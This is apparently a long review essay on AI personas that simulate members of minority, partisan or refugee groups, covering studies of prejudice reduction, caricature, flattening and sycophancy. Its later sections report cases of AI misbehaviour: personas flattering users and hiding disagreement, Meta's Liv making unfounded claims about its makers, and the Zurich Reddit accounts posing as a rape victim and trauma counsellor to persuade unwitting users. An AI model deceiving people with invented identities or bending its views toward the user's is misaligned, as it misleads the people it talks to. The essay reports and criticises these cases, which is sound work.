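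In the planned study, 70 white university students will talk with a 3D character on their phones once a day for three days. The students type and the character answers aloud. For half of them, the character is Black and describes itself as Nigerian. For the rest, it is white and comes from another city in the student's own country. Both characters are university students of the participant's gender.

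Each daily conversation goes through the same stages:

- **Personal acquaintance.** The student and the character exchange personal experiences, so that the student gets to know an individual and feels less anxious.
- **Group identity.** The conversation then brings in the group each belongs to, to encourage generalisation.
- **Shared identity.** Finally the script introduces a group that includes both of them, and they work together on a task, which changes from day to day.

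The script is based on the dual identity model, so its last stage keeps the separate identities and adds a shared one. Replacing both identities with a common one instead, such as "we are all Italians", can make a minority feel pressure to assimilate.

Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested the last step with a chatbot that did not play a character. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, 658 white Americans exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants. The chatbot argued that immigrants were fellow Americans, that they were both Latin American and American, or that they were a separate group. A control group discussed technology in daily life.

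Both arguments for a shared identity made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and the dual version made them more likely to see immigrants as belonging to both groups. Participants in these two conditions were also more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but the researchers detected no direct effect on their behaviour or their beliefs about diversity. If the same holds for avatars, the shared-identity stage may change how students classify the Nigerian character more easily than how they treat a Nigerian neighbour.

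The white character is a demanding comparison because it follows the same kind of script, so any advantage of the Black character must come from its group and not from a pleasant chat or a novel app. Manfredi and colleagues also plan to measure attitudes again a week later and to include an implicit prejudice test, which times how quickly people pair Black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words.

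But the experiment is probably too small. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming an effect of 0.36, based on earlier research on online contact. If the true effect is 0.25, the average that Pereira da Costa and colleagues found for digital contact, they would need about twice as many students. They also calculated the sample size for a significance threshold of 0.05 but intend to apply a stricter one of 0.0125, which makes a real effect even easier to miss.

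They also plan to drop students who did not feel that the conversations met Allport's conditions, including equal status. This could bias the result, because a prejudiced student may be less likely to feel equal to a Black character than to a white one. Dropping such students would leave a less prejudiced group among those who talked with the Black character, even if the conversations changed nobody's attitudes.

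The closest completed work took place in virtual reality. Tassinari's *The virtual cure for real-world prejudice* (2024) reports two preregistered studies in Finland and Italy in which white participants cooperated with a Black avatar. In the first, with 53 people, this reduced explicit prejudice towards minorities that were not part of the encounter. That would be unusually wide generalisation, but the sample is small. VICTR Lab's *Intergroup contact in VR Publication* summarises a larger study of 262 Americans, which found that positive contact with virtual humans made people see more overlap between themselves and the other. Acceptance of outgroup characters rose when participants took on a stranger's face, so part of what virtual reality offers is a change in the user's own body, which a chat window cannot provide.

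### Contradicting the stereotype on purpose

Manfredi and colleagues try to keep stereotypes out of their characters' language. Hermann and colleagues propose going further and building AI products that contradict stereotypes of the group they represent. They argue that existing AI systems often either reinforce prejudice or avoid the subject, so leaving them unchanged is not neutral.

Hermann and colleagues see several advantages over meetings between people. Contact with an AI product can be private, free of judgement and repeated with every use. The product can also be useful in itself, so someone who would never volunteer for a contact programme might consult a car-repair assistant with a woman's name and voice every month and get sound advice each time. The researchers even count it as an advantage that such contact is unavoidable. This would reach the most prejudiced people, who stay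 away from contact programmes, but it would give people a treatment they had not asked for.

One objection to surprising characters is that people may not accept them as typical of their group, as happened with the surprising chatbots in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Lira Luttges and colleagues also point out that a designer may not need to engineer the surprise, since an accurate portrayal already contradicts a stereotype that exaggerates. This approach is safer where it works, because the designer never has to misrepresent the group. It helps less when a stereotype has some basis in fact, such as the shortage of women in a trade, and the harm lies in what people infer from it.

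Making the AI more human-like also has risks. In two preregistered experiments with 2,065 Americans, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025, *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype*) found that human-like chatbots made a sexist stereotype more believable to conservative women. People tend to trust a chatbot more when it seems human, and that trust extends to what it tells them. The same trust could make a corrective message more persuasive, so the finding is more a reason to be careful about what human-like chatbots say than a reason to avoid them.

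*AI-induced dehumanization* describes how dealing with human-like machines, which people judge to be less human than people, may lead them to judge real people as less human too, and so to treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities no human could have, or when people thought it could reason but not feel. Personas for simulated contact are usually meant to seem warm and emotional, so they lack the second protection.

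### Two weeks with Holly

The most informative experiment in which a chatbot plays a member of a stigmatised group is about depression. In *From Interaction to Attitude*, Song, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) used scripted messages and replies from GPT-3.5 to create Holly, a university student with depression. Holly's introduction made clear that it was not human. Students at universities in Singapore chatted with Holly for 10 to 20 minutes a day for two weeks, much longer than in any of the partisan studies, and 78 completed enough of the tasks to be counted.

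Every other day, Holly told a short story about living with depression, such as managing to serve only one table in a restaurant job where it used to serve five or six, and then asked for the student's thoughts and advice. The three versions of the chatbot differed in the learning task that followed. One group read material about mental illness, another took turns with Holly writing and correcting summaries of the same material, and the third wrote summaries with Holly about sleep.

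For the main measure, students rated how willing they were to rent a room to someone like Holly, work alongside them or trust them with children. Scores range from 0 to 21, with higher scores meaning more distance. Scores fell from about 11.5 to between 8.5 and 9 in all three groups, a large drop. Fear, avoidance and the belief that such people are dangerous also decreased.

Every group talked to Holly, so we don't know what would have happened without it. Students might have learned which answers sounded tolerant just from answering questions about mental illness for two weeks. The basis for their answers also changed, from a short description of a person in the first survey to the Holly they had come to know in the second. The drop may partly show that they liked Holly, and a student who would happily rent Holly a room might still be wary of another applicant with depression.

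Cooperation did not increase the effect. Students who wrote summaries with Holly rated it as more intelligent, showed it more empathy in the chats and were more likely to describe the relationship as equal, but social distance fell by about the same amount among students who had only read. This matches Lowe's finding that experiments that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest.

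In the group that studied sleep, support for forcing treatment on people like Holly rose from 4.17 to 4.65 on a nine-point scale, which looks like harm. It fell in the two groups that studied mental illness. Some students in the sleep group found it odd that a character who described struggling at work was such a competent tutor, and the researchers conclude that a persona's behaviour should fit its story. But the statistical test behind this result compared the groups' overall levels of support, which already differed before the chats, and did not establish that their attitudes moved in different directions.

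The students' confusion is still a problem for counter-stereotypical design. Many people with depression are competent tutors, so it was realistic for Holly to be both, but some students saw a contradiction and resolved it by doubting the character.

### An AI in the chair

AI can also help with intergroup contact without simulating a group member. Hata and colleagues cite an experiment in Afghanistan by Sahab and colleagues (2024), in which an AI ran discussions between real members of different ethnic groups. The experiment took place in May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban, a mostly Pashtun movement, returned to power and tensions with other groups rose.

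The researchers recruited 128 educated, English-speaking Afghans, of whom 64 were Pashtun, 32 Tajik and 32 Hazara. They put them in single-sex groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two members of another ethnic group. Each comment appeared under a letter and the writer's ethnicity. The groups first spent two hours writing a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets in a live text discussion. They then spent three days on a plan for upgrading informal settlements, with members contributing whenever they liked.

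Twenty-four of the 32 groups included a program labelled "AI facilitator". It classified each comment as an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against, and then posted prompts. For example, if someone suggested cultural exchange programmes, it might post a question about their merits. It posted about once for every three comments, expressed no opinions and had no ethnic identity. The other eight groups had the same discussions without it.

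The prejudice measure was the closest relationship a participant would accept with a member of the other group, from 1 (marriage) to 7 (exclusion from the country). With the facilitator, the average fell from 3.04 to 2.78. Without it, the average rose from 2.50 to 3.00, though this rise alone was not statistically significant. Anxiety about meeting the other group fell from 1.34 to 1.17 on a five-point scale with the facilitator and stayed at 1.20 without it. The change in each measure differed significantly between the two conditions. Participants with a facilitator also contributed more ideas and wrote roughly a quarter more.

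These results are weaker than they look, for much the same reason as in the Japanese experiment. The groups with a facilitator started out more prejudiced and more anxious, so they had more room to improve. By the end, the two conditions differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations in prejudice and hardly at all in anxiety, which had been near the bottom of the scale from the start.

The most important condition, the groups without a facilitator, was also small, with only 32 people in eight groups. The analysis treated these people as independent even though they had spent days talking to each other. One quarrel in one group could have shifted the average noticeably. The researchers did not preregister the study, because they were unsure whether they could carry it out under the Taliban. They took their last measurements straight after the discussions.

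As a way of bringing groups together, though, the design avoids several problems of a simulated partner. A Hazara participant who read a caricature of Hazaras could answer it at once, and a Pashtun who had a civil exchange learned how some actual Hazaras behave. But members of both groups have to turn up and share a language. The researchers required English, which excluded 233 applicants, and only 146 of the 1,226 eligible people were women. GroupEnvoy could reach people across a language barrier, and an AI facilitator could then run a meeting for those who became willing to have one.

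## How accurately language models portray the groups they speak for

Two of the Chinese students whose statements GroupEnvoy draws on could compare its replies with what they had said. A chatbot meant to represent all Republicans has no such record, so the only way to judge its accuracy is to find out what many Republicans think.

A persona may express the group's typical views more strongly than its members do, or show signs of membership more often. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced greetings such as "Hey girl!" when told to be a Black woman, and "Hey, friend!" when told to be a White man.

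Flattening, or loss of variety, can be seen only by comparing many replies. Models answering as non-binary people repeatedly described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more varied answers, and one said they use both "he" and "they".

A language model can give an outsider's view of a group, meaning a portrayal that resembles what other people imagine about it. When asked for a blind or partially sighted person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see crowds at the border. A blind voter would be more likely to talk about immigration itself than about being blind.

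The remaining failure is flattery that hides real disagreement. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, for example, many participants thought the disagreeing opponent had agreed with them. Flattery makes the group seem closer to the user, whereas exaggeration usually makes it seem further away. These errors can offset each other, so a persona can look accurate on average while misleading most of the people who talk to it.

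### Why training produces these errors

Little of the text that language models learn from identifies its author. A blind person writing about taxes rarely mentions being blind, and when the words "blind person" do appear, the writer may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws more on text about blind people than on text by them. This is how Wang and colleagues explain why a model's portrayal of a group can reflect an outsider's view.

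They also argue that training causes flattening because it rewards a model for producing the most likely words. If 60 per cent of a group supports a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer will support it every time. This cannot fully explain flattening, because a model that matched the probabilities in its training text would oppose the policy in 40 per cent of its answers. Developers later adjust chatbots to be consistent and inoffensive, which probably narrows their answers further. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers in the study. These adjustments cannot be the only cause either, because a model whose developers had left out training examples with moralising replies also gave less varied answers than people did.

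*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared real users of the social network X with language models instructed to imitate them. Political hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in the models' posts as in the users'. According to the researchers, slogans and labels strongly predict the text around them, so models learn to give them extra weight.

Models learn to flatter largely from the stage of training in which people rate their answers, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In the experiments in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), even a hint about the questioner's party shifted the models' political answers far more than a statement that the questioner was a student or a retiree did. A Democrat who talks politics with a Republican persona gives such hints in almost every message.

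### Comparing models with members and outsiders

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether models portray a group as outsiders imagine it. They collected written answers from 3,200 people in the United States, some answering as members of a group and others as they imagined a member would. They then told four models to answer as a member, and gathered 100 answers per question from each source.

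The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. The questions covered what life is like for the group, political opinions, and whether a message was offensive. The researchers used six measures of similarity. One converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculates how far a model's answer is from the nearest answer by a group member and the nearest by an outsider.

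With four models and six measures, each persona had 24 comparisons on the question about life in the group. The persona's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' answers in 23 comparisons for the White persona, 18 for the persona with impaired vision and 16 for the non-binary persona. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons per persona, answers closer to the outsiders' were most common for non-binary people (32), people with impaired vision (27), members of Generation Z (27) and women (26), and much less common for White people (15). The researchers found no such pattern in judgements of offensive messages, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

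Language models can portray even a majority group inaccurately, as the result for White people shows. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from other people. For non-binary and blind people, the problem is instead that others discuss them often.

These counts record how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. Outsiders can also be right about a group. But presenting an outsider's view is an especially damaging error in simulated contact, because the user is an outsider too. A user who hears an outsider's idea of a Moroccan immigrant learns little more than the Italian students did by imagining Mouna.

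The evidence of flattening was more consistent. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them.

Wang and colleagues also tried several remedies, including replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, probably because people's own writing appears with their names more often than with such labels. Using names helped less for White personas, and it can't be done for groups without distinctive names, such as blind people or Republicans.

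Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not make its answers as varied as people's. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure except the number of unusual words. In most of the models, detailed personas with a pet and a favourite meal produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels did. The researchers tested these personas only as a way to gather many different ideas, so the results do not show that such personas represent a group better.

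### Caricatures of partisans

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes measuring caricature by two components. Individuation is how easily readers can distinguish the persona's text from what the model writes on the same topic without a persona. Exaggeration is how far the persona's typical features crowd out the topic. A simulated Republican who discusses gardening differently from the model's default voice shows individuation, which may be accurate. One who turns every question about gardening into a speech about freedom also shows exaggeration.

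Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations were among the most susceptible to caricature when they portrayed political or marginalised groups, or when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Uncontroversial topics are not a safer choice for designers, because they give the model less to write about apart from the persona's identity.

Later tests compared partisan personas with real partisans. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared where models and people placed the parties on issue scales from 1 to 7. The models usually got the direction of the difference between the parties right, but they tended to place the parties further apart than people did.

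Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, traced the exaggeration to particular sentences in the instructions. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, turning each person's answers into statements such as "You are a strong Democrat". The instructions also stated that a persona hated any group the respondent had rated at 10 or below on the feeling thermometer, and loved any group rated at 90 or above.

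The full personas overstated the gap between warmth towards their own party and warmth towards the other by 15 points. Removing the statements of love and hate made the gap match the survey but did not improve the personas' views of character. All the Democratic personas still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican personas described Democrats the same way. This changed only when the researchers also removed the sentence naming the persona's party, but the warmth gap was then smaller than the real one, so no version matched people on everything.

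Michailidis and colleagues suggest that surveys record people's opinions but not how much they care about them. A man who dislikes the other party may rarely think about it, but a persona instructed to have that dislike brings it to every conversation. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not reduce the effect of the political statements, so adding a few hobbies is unlikely to make a partisan persona less partisan.

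Their personas posted messages and filled in questionnaires but did not talk to human users. The result is still worrying for simulated contact, because a partisan chatbot needs a party label, and the label made the personas express such negative views of their opponents. Lira Luttges and colleagues, however, got mild replies from a prompt containing little besides the party label, perhaps because users asked about the environment and not about Democrats.

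Models flatten some groups more than others. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), researchers had models write self-descriptions for many demographic groups. The descriptions for non-binary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied and contained more words typical of the group, while those for male personas were among the most varied.

### Simulated respondents and digital twins

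Many of the best tests come from attempts to replace survey respondents with language models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work. The models usually reproduced the direction of the relationships between answers. But each simulated employee's answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for real employees.

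The researchers also calculated a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of answers resembled those of the whole human sample. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A statistical formula that used other employees' answers and no language model scored 0.82.

The models did not exaggerate every group difference. Changing only the job role in a profile shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing only education shifted them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44. Exaggeration may be worse for political identities, which attract more slogans and more commentary from opponents.

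A digital twin is a model instructed to answer as one particular person, using a large amount of information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin's answers to new questions with that person's own. Olivier Toubia worked on both this project and the synthetic-contact studies.

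| Instructions to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers by the person | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so even random guessing scores fairly well. Giving the model a person's 500 answers barely improved accuracy over giving it their age, party and education. The answers helped more with ranking people, for example by how strongly they would agree with a statement, but the correlation was still low, at 0.20.

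The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the personas with only demographic facts than to those of the people the twins were meant to copy. Correlations were lower for political questions, and accuracy was lower for people with less education, less income or strong political views. A model can have a low average error just by giving everyone a typical answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, gives the same warning.

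Language models may portray people more accurately when they are given interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an earlier project in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interview transcripts to build "twins", or simulations of individual people. These twins predicted people's answers to a well-known American survey 83 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with 74 per cent for twins built from demographic facts. Peng and colleagues point out that famous surveys may appear in the models' training data, and that they could not check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions. Still, people in an interview talk about what matters to them, which a questionnaire does not record.

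### Whether newer models do better

Models are improving at estimating what share of a group holds an opinion. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with real surveys and expressed each model's accuracy as a number of respondents. A model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates are, on average, as close to the truth as a poll of 20 randomly chosen people. On 961 older survey questions, small open models were worth 6 to 8 respondents. Two of the strongest current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were worth 21 and 23 respectively.

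If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, a poll of 100 people would typically miss the true percentage by about 5 points, and a poll of 23 by about 10. A persona based on such an estimate could easily present a minority opinion as the majority one. The average also hides large differences between questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), researchers trained 85 models of the same design with increasing amounts of computing power and found that larger models simulated opinions better. The improvement was less reliable for populations that rarely appear in English web text.

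Newer models have not clearly improved at answering as an individual. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated their test with 47 models, including releases from autumn 2026, and compared successive releases in ten product lines. In five lines, the newest release scored below an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score reliably higher in any. Lee (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found that the newest of three Llama models did worst on two of three main measures. Peng and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4.1, although they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

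These findings are compatible, because estimating a percentage is a different task from speaking as one person. A model may accurately estimate how Republicans divide on an issue and still produce the same stereotypical Republican every time. Wang and colleagues expected the problems they found to persist as long as developers train models in the same way. The tests of individual answers are consistent with that, but repeating their comparison with current models would provide much stronger evidence.

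### A guide that is less wrong than the learner

Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that a chatbot only has to be "less wrong than the learner", and their before-and-after study provides data to test this claim.

The researchers asked Democrats and Republicans how much they agreed with six statements, such as that they would accept some inconvenience to help the environment. Participants answered from 1 to 5, with higher scores showing more concern, and guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers also gave the statements to each chatbot and calculated its average score from the probabilities the model assigned to the numbers 1 to 5.

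| Group portrayed | Real average | Other party's average guess | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both chatbots exaggerated their party's position. They were 1.49 points apart, about three and a half times the real gap of 0.42 points between the parties. The Republican chatbot was still much more accurate than the average Democrat's guess about Republicans, with a score 0.65 points too low compared with 1.57 for the guess.

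The Democratic chatbot was less accurate than Republicans' average guess, at 0.43 points too high compared with 0.19 too low. Yet after Republicans talked with it for ten minutes, their average individual error fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Among Democrats, who talked with the Republican chatbot, the error fell from 1.68 to 1.05.

An average guess can be accurate even when most individual guesses are not. If one Republican guesses 3.2 and another 5.0, their average of 4.1 is almost exactly right, although both are off by more than 0.8. The typical Republican was off by 0.70, so for many of them the chatbot was more accurate than their own guess.

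The rule can be stated more exactly. Let t be the group's true average, g a person's guess and b the chatbot's position. If the conversation moves the person a fraction w of the way towards the chatbot, then:

new error = (1 − w)(g − t) + w(b − t)

Suppose three Republicans each move a quarter of the way towards the chatbot's 4.58, when the truth is 4.15:

| First guess | Error before | New guess | Error after |
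|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.15 too low | 3.40 | 0.75 too low |
| 3.85 | 0.30 too low | 4.03 | 0.12 too low |
| 4.40 | 0.25 too high | 4.45 | 0.30 too high |

The person who guessed 3.85 became more accurate even though the chatbot was more wrong than they were, because it erred in the opposite direction and they moved only part of the way towards it. The person who guessed 4.40 already overestimated how concerned Democrats are about the environment, and the chatbot increased that overestimate. So moving towards a chatbot that is less wrong than the person always makes them more accurate, but moving towards one that is more wrong can also help if the two err in opposite directions.

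This arithmetic shows how the chatbots could have improved people's beliefs, but the study can't show that they did, because it had no control group that guessed twice without talking to a partisan chatbot. On average, each party had underestimated the other's concern for the environment, so anything that raised people's second guesses, including a wish to seem fair-minded, would also have reduced the errors. Lira Luttges and colleagues advise more caution about these gains than about the warmth they measured in randomised experiments. They could have tested whether the chatbots caused the gains by asking the people who chatted about pets to make the same guesses twice.

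The real averages also came from the participants, who take online surveys for pay. If the Republicans among them care more about the environment than Republicans elsewhere, Democrats and the chatbot were both more accurate than they appear.

A chatbot's questionnaire score is also an imperfect guide to what it tells users. In this study, the researchers classed only 1.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages as confirming a stereotype. The Republican chatbot could therefore score below real Republicans on the questionnaire and still sound moderate in conversation, perhaps because the model adjusted its replies to suit a Democratic user.

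### When the rule fails

Exaggerated portrayals do the most harm to people who are already well informed. A Republican with many Democratic friends may know roughly what Democrats think about the environment, and a chatbot that exaggerates in the direction of any error they still make can only make their estimate worse. A programme could avoid this by asking users to guess first and giving those who are already close the survey result instead.

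The rule also fails when a model was trained on little good text about a group, since its portrayal may then be less accurate than what the user already believes. Bang and colleagues found that even the best model gave only as much information as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover Africa and Latin America. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared personas with people in Bangladesh on culturally specific questions, and every model did much worse than the people. Even an inaccurate persona might improve the beliefs of a user who knows nothing about Bangladesh, but that user would have no way to notice its errors.

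A persona can improve someone's estimate of a group's average view while giving a false picture of how much its members differ. Republicans' answers about the environment varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with 0.77 for Democrats. Someone who talks to one moderately pro-environment Republican chatbot might move their estimate of the Republican average from 2.16 towards 3.73, then conclude that nearly all Republicans think alike. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured only the average, so their accuracy scores would not reveal this mistake.

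### Checking a persona before use

A builder could catch many of these errors by comparing the chatbot's answers with a recent survey of the group's views on the planned topic. The survey needs to show the full spread of answers and have a large enough sample to be reliable. On the environmental scale, the study's sample of 252 Republicans had a standard deviation of 1.06, which gives their average a margin of error of about 0.13 points. The chatbot's error of 0.65 points is five times as large, so sampling error in the survey cannot explain it.

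The next step is to ask the persona the survey questions many times and compare the average and spread of its answers, and their distance from other groups' answers, with the real figures. The builder should ask the questions both in conversation and as a questionnaire, with test users who sound like Democrats, Republicans or neither. If the persona's opinions shift toward the user's, it is sycophantic. Asking real users to guess the survey results would show whether the persona is more accurate than they are.

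Comparing one model with another is a poor way to check accuracy. Bang and colleagues found that when the best model was off by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

Including real survey results in the model's instructions is a better remedy. When Bang and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.2 how the whole population had answered a question and asked it to estimate the answers of subgroups, such as supporters of one party, its estimates became as accurate as a survey of 163 subgroup members, up from 27. On a question that splits 60 to 40, that would cut the typical error from about 9 percentage points to 4. If the survey reports Republicans' answers separately, the builder of a Republican persona can use those directly. The builder should then test the persona on questions left out of the instructions, because repeating a number from the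 instructions is little evidence of accuracy.

Even when a model has accurate percentages for a group, it still has to turn them into individual personas. If 40 per cent of the group supports a policy, the persona could support it in four conversations out of ten. Choosing each opinion separately would produce odd combinations, so it would be safer to base each persona on the full set of answers from one anonymous respondent. The instructions should also include how much that person cares about each issue, since Michailidis and colleagues found that personas given only survey answers become constantly preoccupied with those issues. A user who meets only one such persona could still assume that the whole group shares its views, unless the persona also mentions how divided the group is.

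Michailidis and colleagues recommend removing one part of the instructions at a time to see its effect, publishing the exact wording and trying different formats. They cite an experiment in which switching the same personas between prose and a bulleted list changed how often they cooperated by up to 76 percentage points. A persona that passed a check would need to be checked again after a change in wording, format or model, since a newer model may do worse.

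No survey covers everything a user might ask, and a blind persona's habit of mentioning its eyesight would not show up in percentages. Members of the group have to read the conversations to catch such problems. A builder could use Wang and colleagues' design for this, mixing the persona's replies with answers written by members and by outsiders, then asking other members which ones sound like their own group.

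## AI personas of refugees and minorities released to the public

A builder who followed that advice would have members of the group read a persona's conversations before the public saw them. Three projects in 2025 instead drew most of their criticism after they had released personas of refugees, minorities or victims of violence to the public. None aimed to reduce prejudice, but each used AI to speak as a member of a real group, so the objections also apply to simulated contact.

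### A refugee and a commander

In May 2025 the Centre for Policy Research at the United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, published *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), a paper about two talking avatars that anyone could try online. Amina plays a middle-aged woman who fled Darfur, in western Sudan, and lives in the Metche refugee camp in Chad. Abdalla plays a commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that drove out many of the camp's refugees. Albrecht proposed that aid workers could ask Amina about needs in the camp when a survey would be too slow or too dangerous, and that diplomats could practise negotiating with Abdalla.

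A program the project calls an "anthropologist agent" gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles for each character, along with literature, folklore, religious texts, local news and social media posts. When a user asks a question, the system searches this collection for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes a reply in character. The avatar then speaks the reply aloud.

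Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the collection, counting an answer as correct if it matched the refugees' most likely answer. Amina got 16 right, but several questions relied on the same fact. Two asked in different words whether most of the refugees were women and children. A persona that always gave the majority's answer would score 20 out of 20, but an aid worker would learn nothing from it about everyone else in the camp. Two of the four mistakes concerned schooling. Amina said she had gone to school, though 77 per cent of the women surveyed had not, and that her children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, though 54 per cent of households said theirs had not. Albrecht calls the test preliminary.

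Abdalla had no such test and was only used in a practice negotiation about aid convoys. The avatar insisted on military escorts, then in its next reply welcomed a monitoring body with no military presence. Albrecht interprets this as a commander's pragmatism, but it could equally be a language model's tendency to go along with the user. A negotiator who prepared with such a reasonable opponent might be badly surprised by a real commander from the RSF, whose actions Human Rights Watch and others have called crimes against humanity.

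The university showed both avatars to aid workers, mediators and development experts at a workshop. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports their objections. One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of refugees could tell their own stories. Others feared that the avatars would reinforce bias or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering".

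Albrecht replied that the project was meant to start a discussion, not to offer a finished tool. Personas should complement contact with refugees and never replace it, organisations should spend as much on governing them as on building them, and the communities portrayed should be able to approve, change or reject them. The paper recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve a persona like Amina, but Amina was already online by then, and the paper describes no such review.

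### Liv

In 2023, Meta launched a set of AI characters with their own Facebook and Instagram profiles. One of them, Liv, had the description "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Few people noticed the characters until the end of 2024, when a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* about plans for more AI products with profiles and pictures, and people went looking for the existing ones.

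*Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv who had made it. According to Star Observer's *Meta Wipes Scrutinised AI Accounts, Including A "Black Queer Momma"*, Liv answered that the team was ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and agreed that this was a glaring omission. In screenshots quoted by the fact-checking site BOOM, Liv added that its existence "currently perpetuates harm" and that Black creators should ideally rebuild it.

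This is poor evidence about Meta's staff, though many people treated it as a confession. A language model has no information about who built it unless someone puts that information in its training data or instructions, and Attiah's questions made it fairly clear which answer would fit. People of Color in Tech (2025) noted that Meta had not said whether Liv's statements were true. The exchange is good evidence of how easily a persona will produce damaging claims about its own origins.

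Meta removed Liv and 27 other characters on 3 January 2025. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) connects the removal to widespread outrage, including the charge of "digital blackface as a service", and reports that users could not block, restrict or report the characters. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2025) gave only the blocking problem as Meta's reason, saying that a bug had caused it and that Meta was removing the accounts to fix it. Meta did not concede that creating Liv had been a mistake.

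### Invented witnesses on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has nearly four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Someone who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich secretly used accounts that posted AI-written replies to try to earn deltas. They wanted to find out how persuasive language models are among people who don't know they are in an experiment.

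*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes three ways of writing the replies. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best. A researcher checked the chosen reply before it was posted.

| How the replies came about | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI given the post and the author's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18 per cent |
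| AI given only the post | 17 per cent |
| AI trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9 per cent |
| Written by human members | 3 per cent |

Guessing the author's personal characteristics made almost no difference. The researchers had a model guess them from each person's posting history, using a prompt that falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

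The AI's advantage over human members is probably smaller than the table suggests. The draft includes only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had replied to by then, because users or moderators had deleted the rest. The Decoder reports final totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 per cent. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, points out that the instructions forbade lying about facts but allowed the AI to make up a persona and share its past experiences. Human debaters allowed to invent a life story might also beat those who stick to their own.

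Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The accounts claimed an identity in the first person in 43 per cent of these comments, appealed to personal experience in 65 per cent and cited formal credentials in only 4 per cent. The identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

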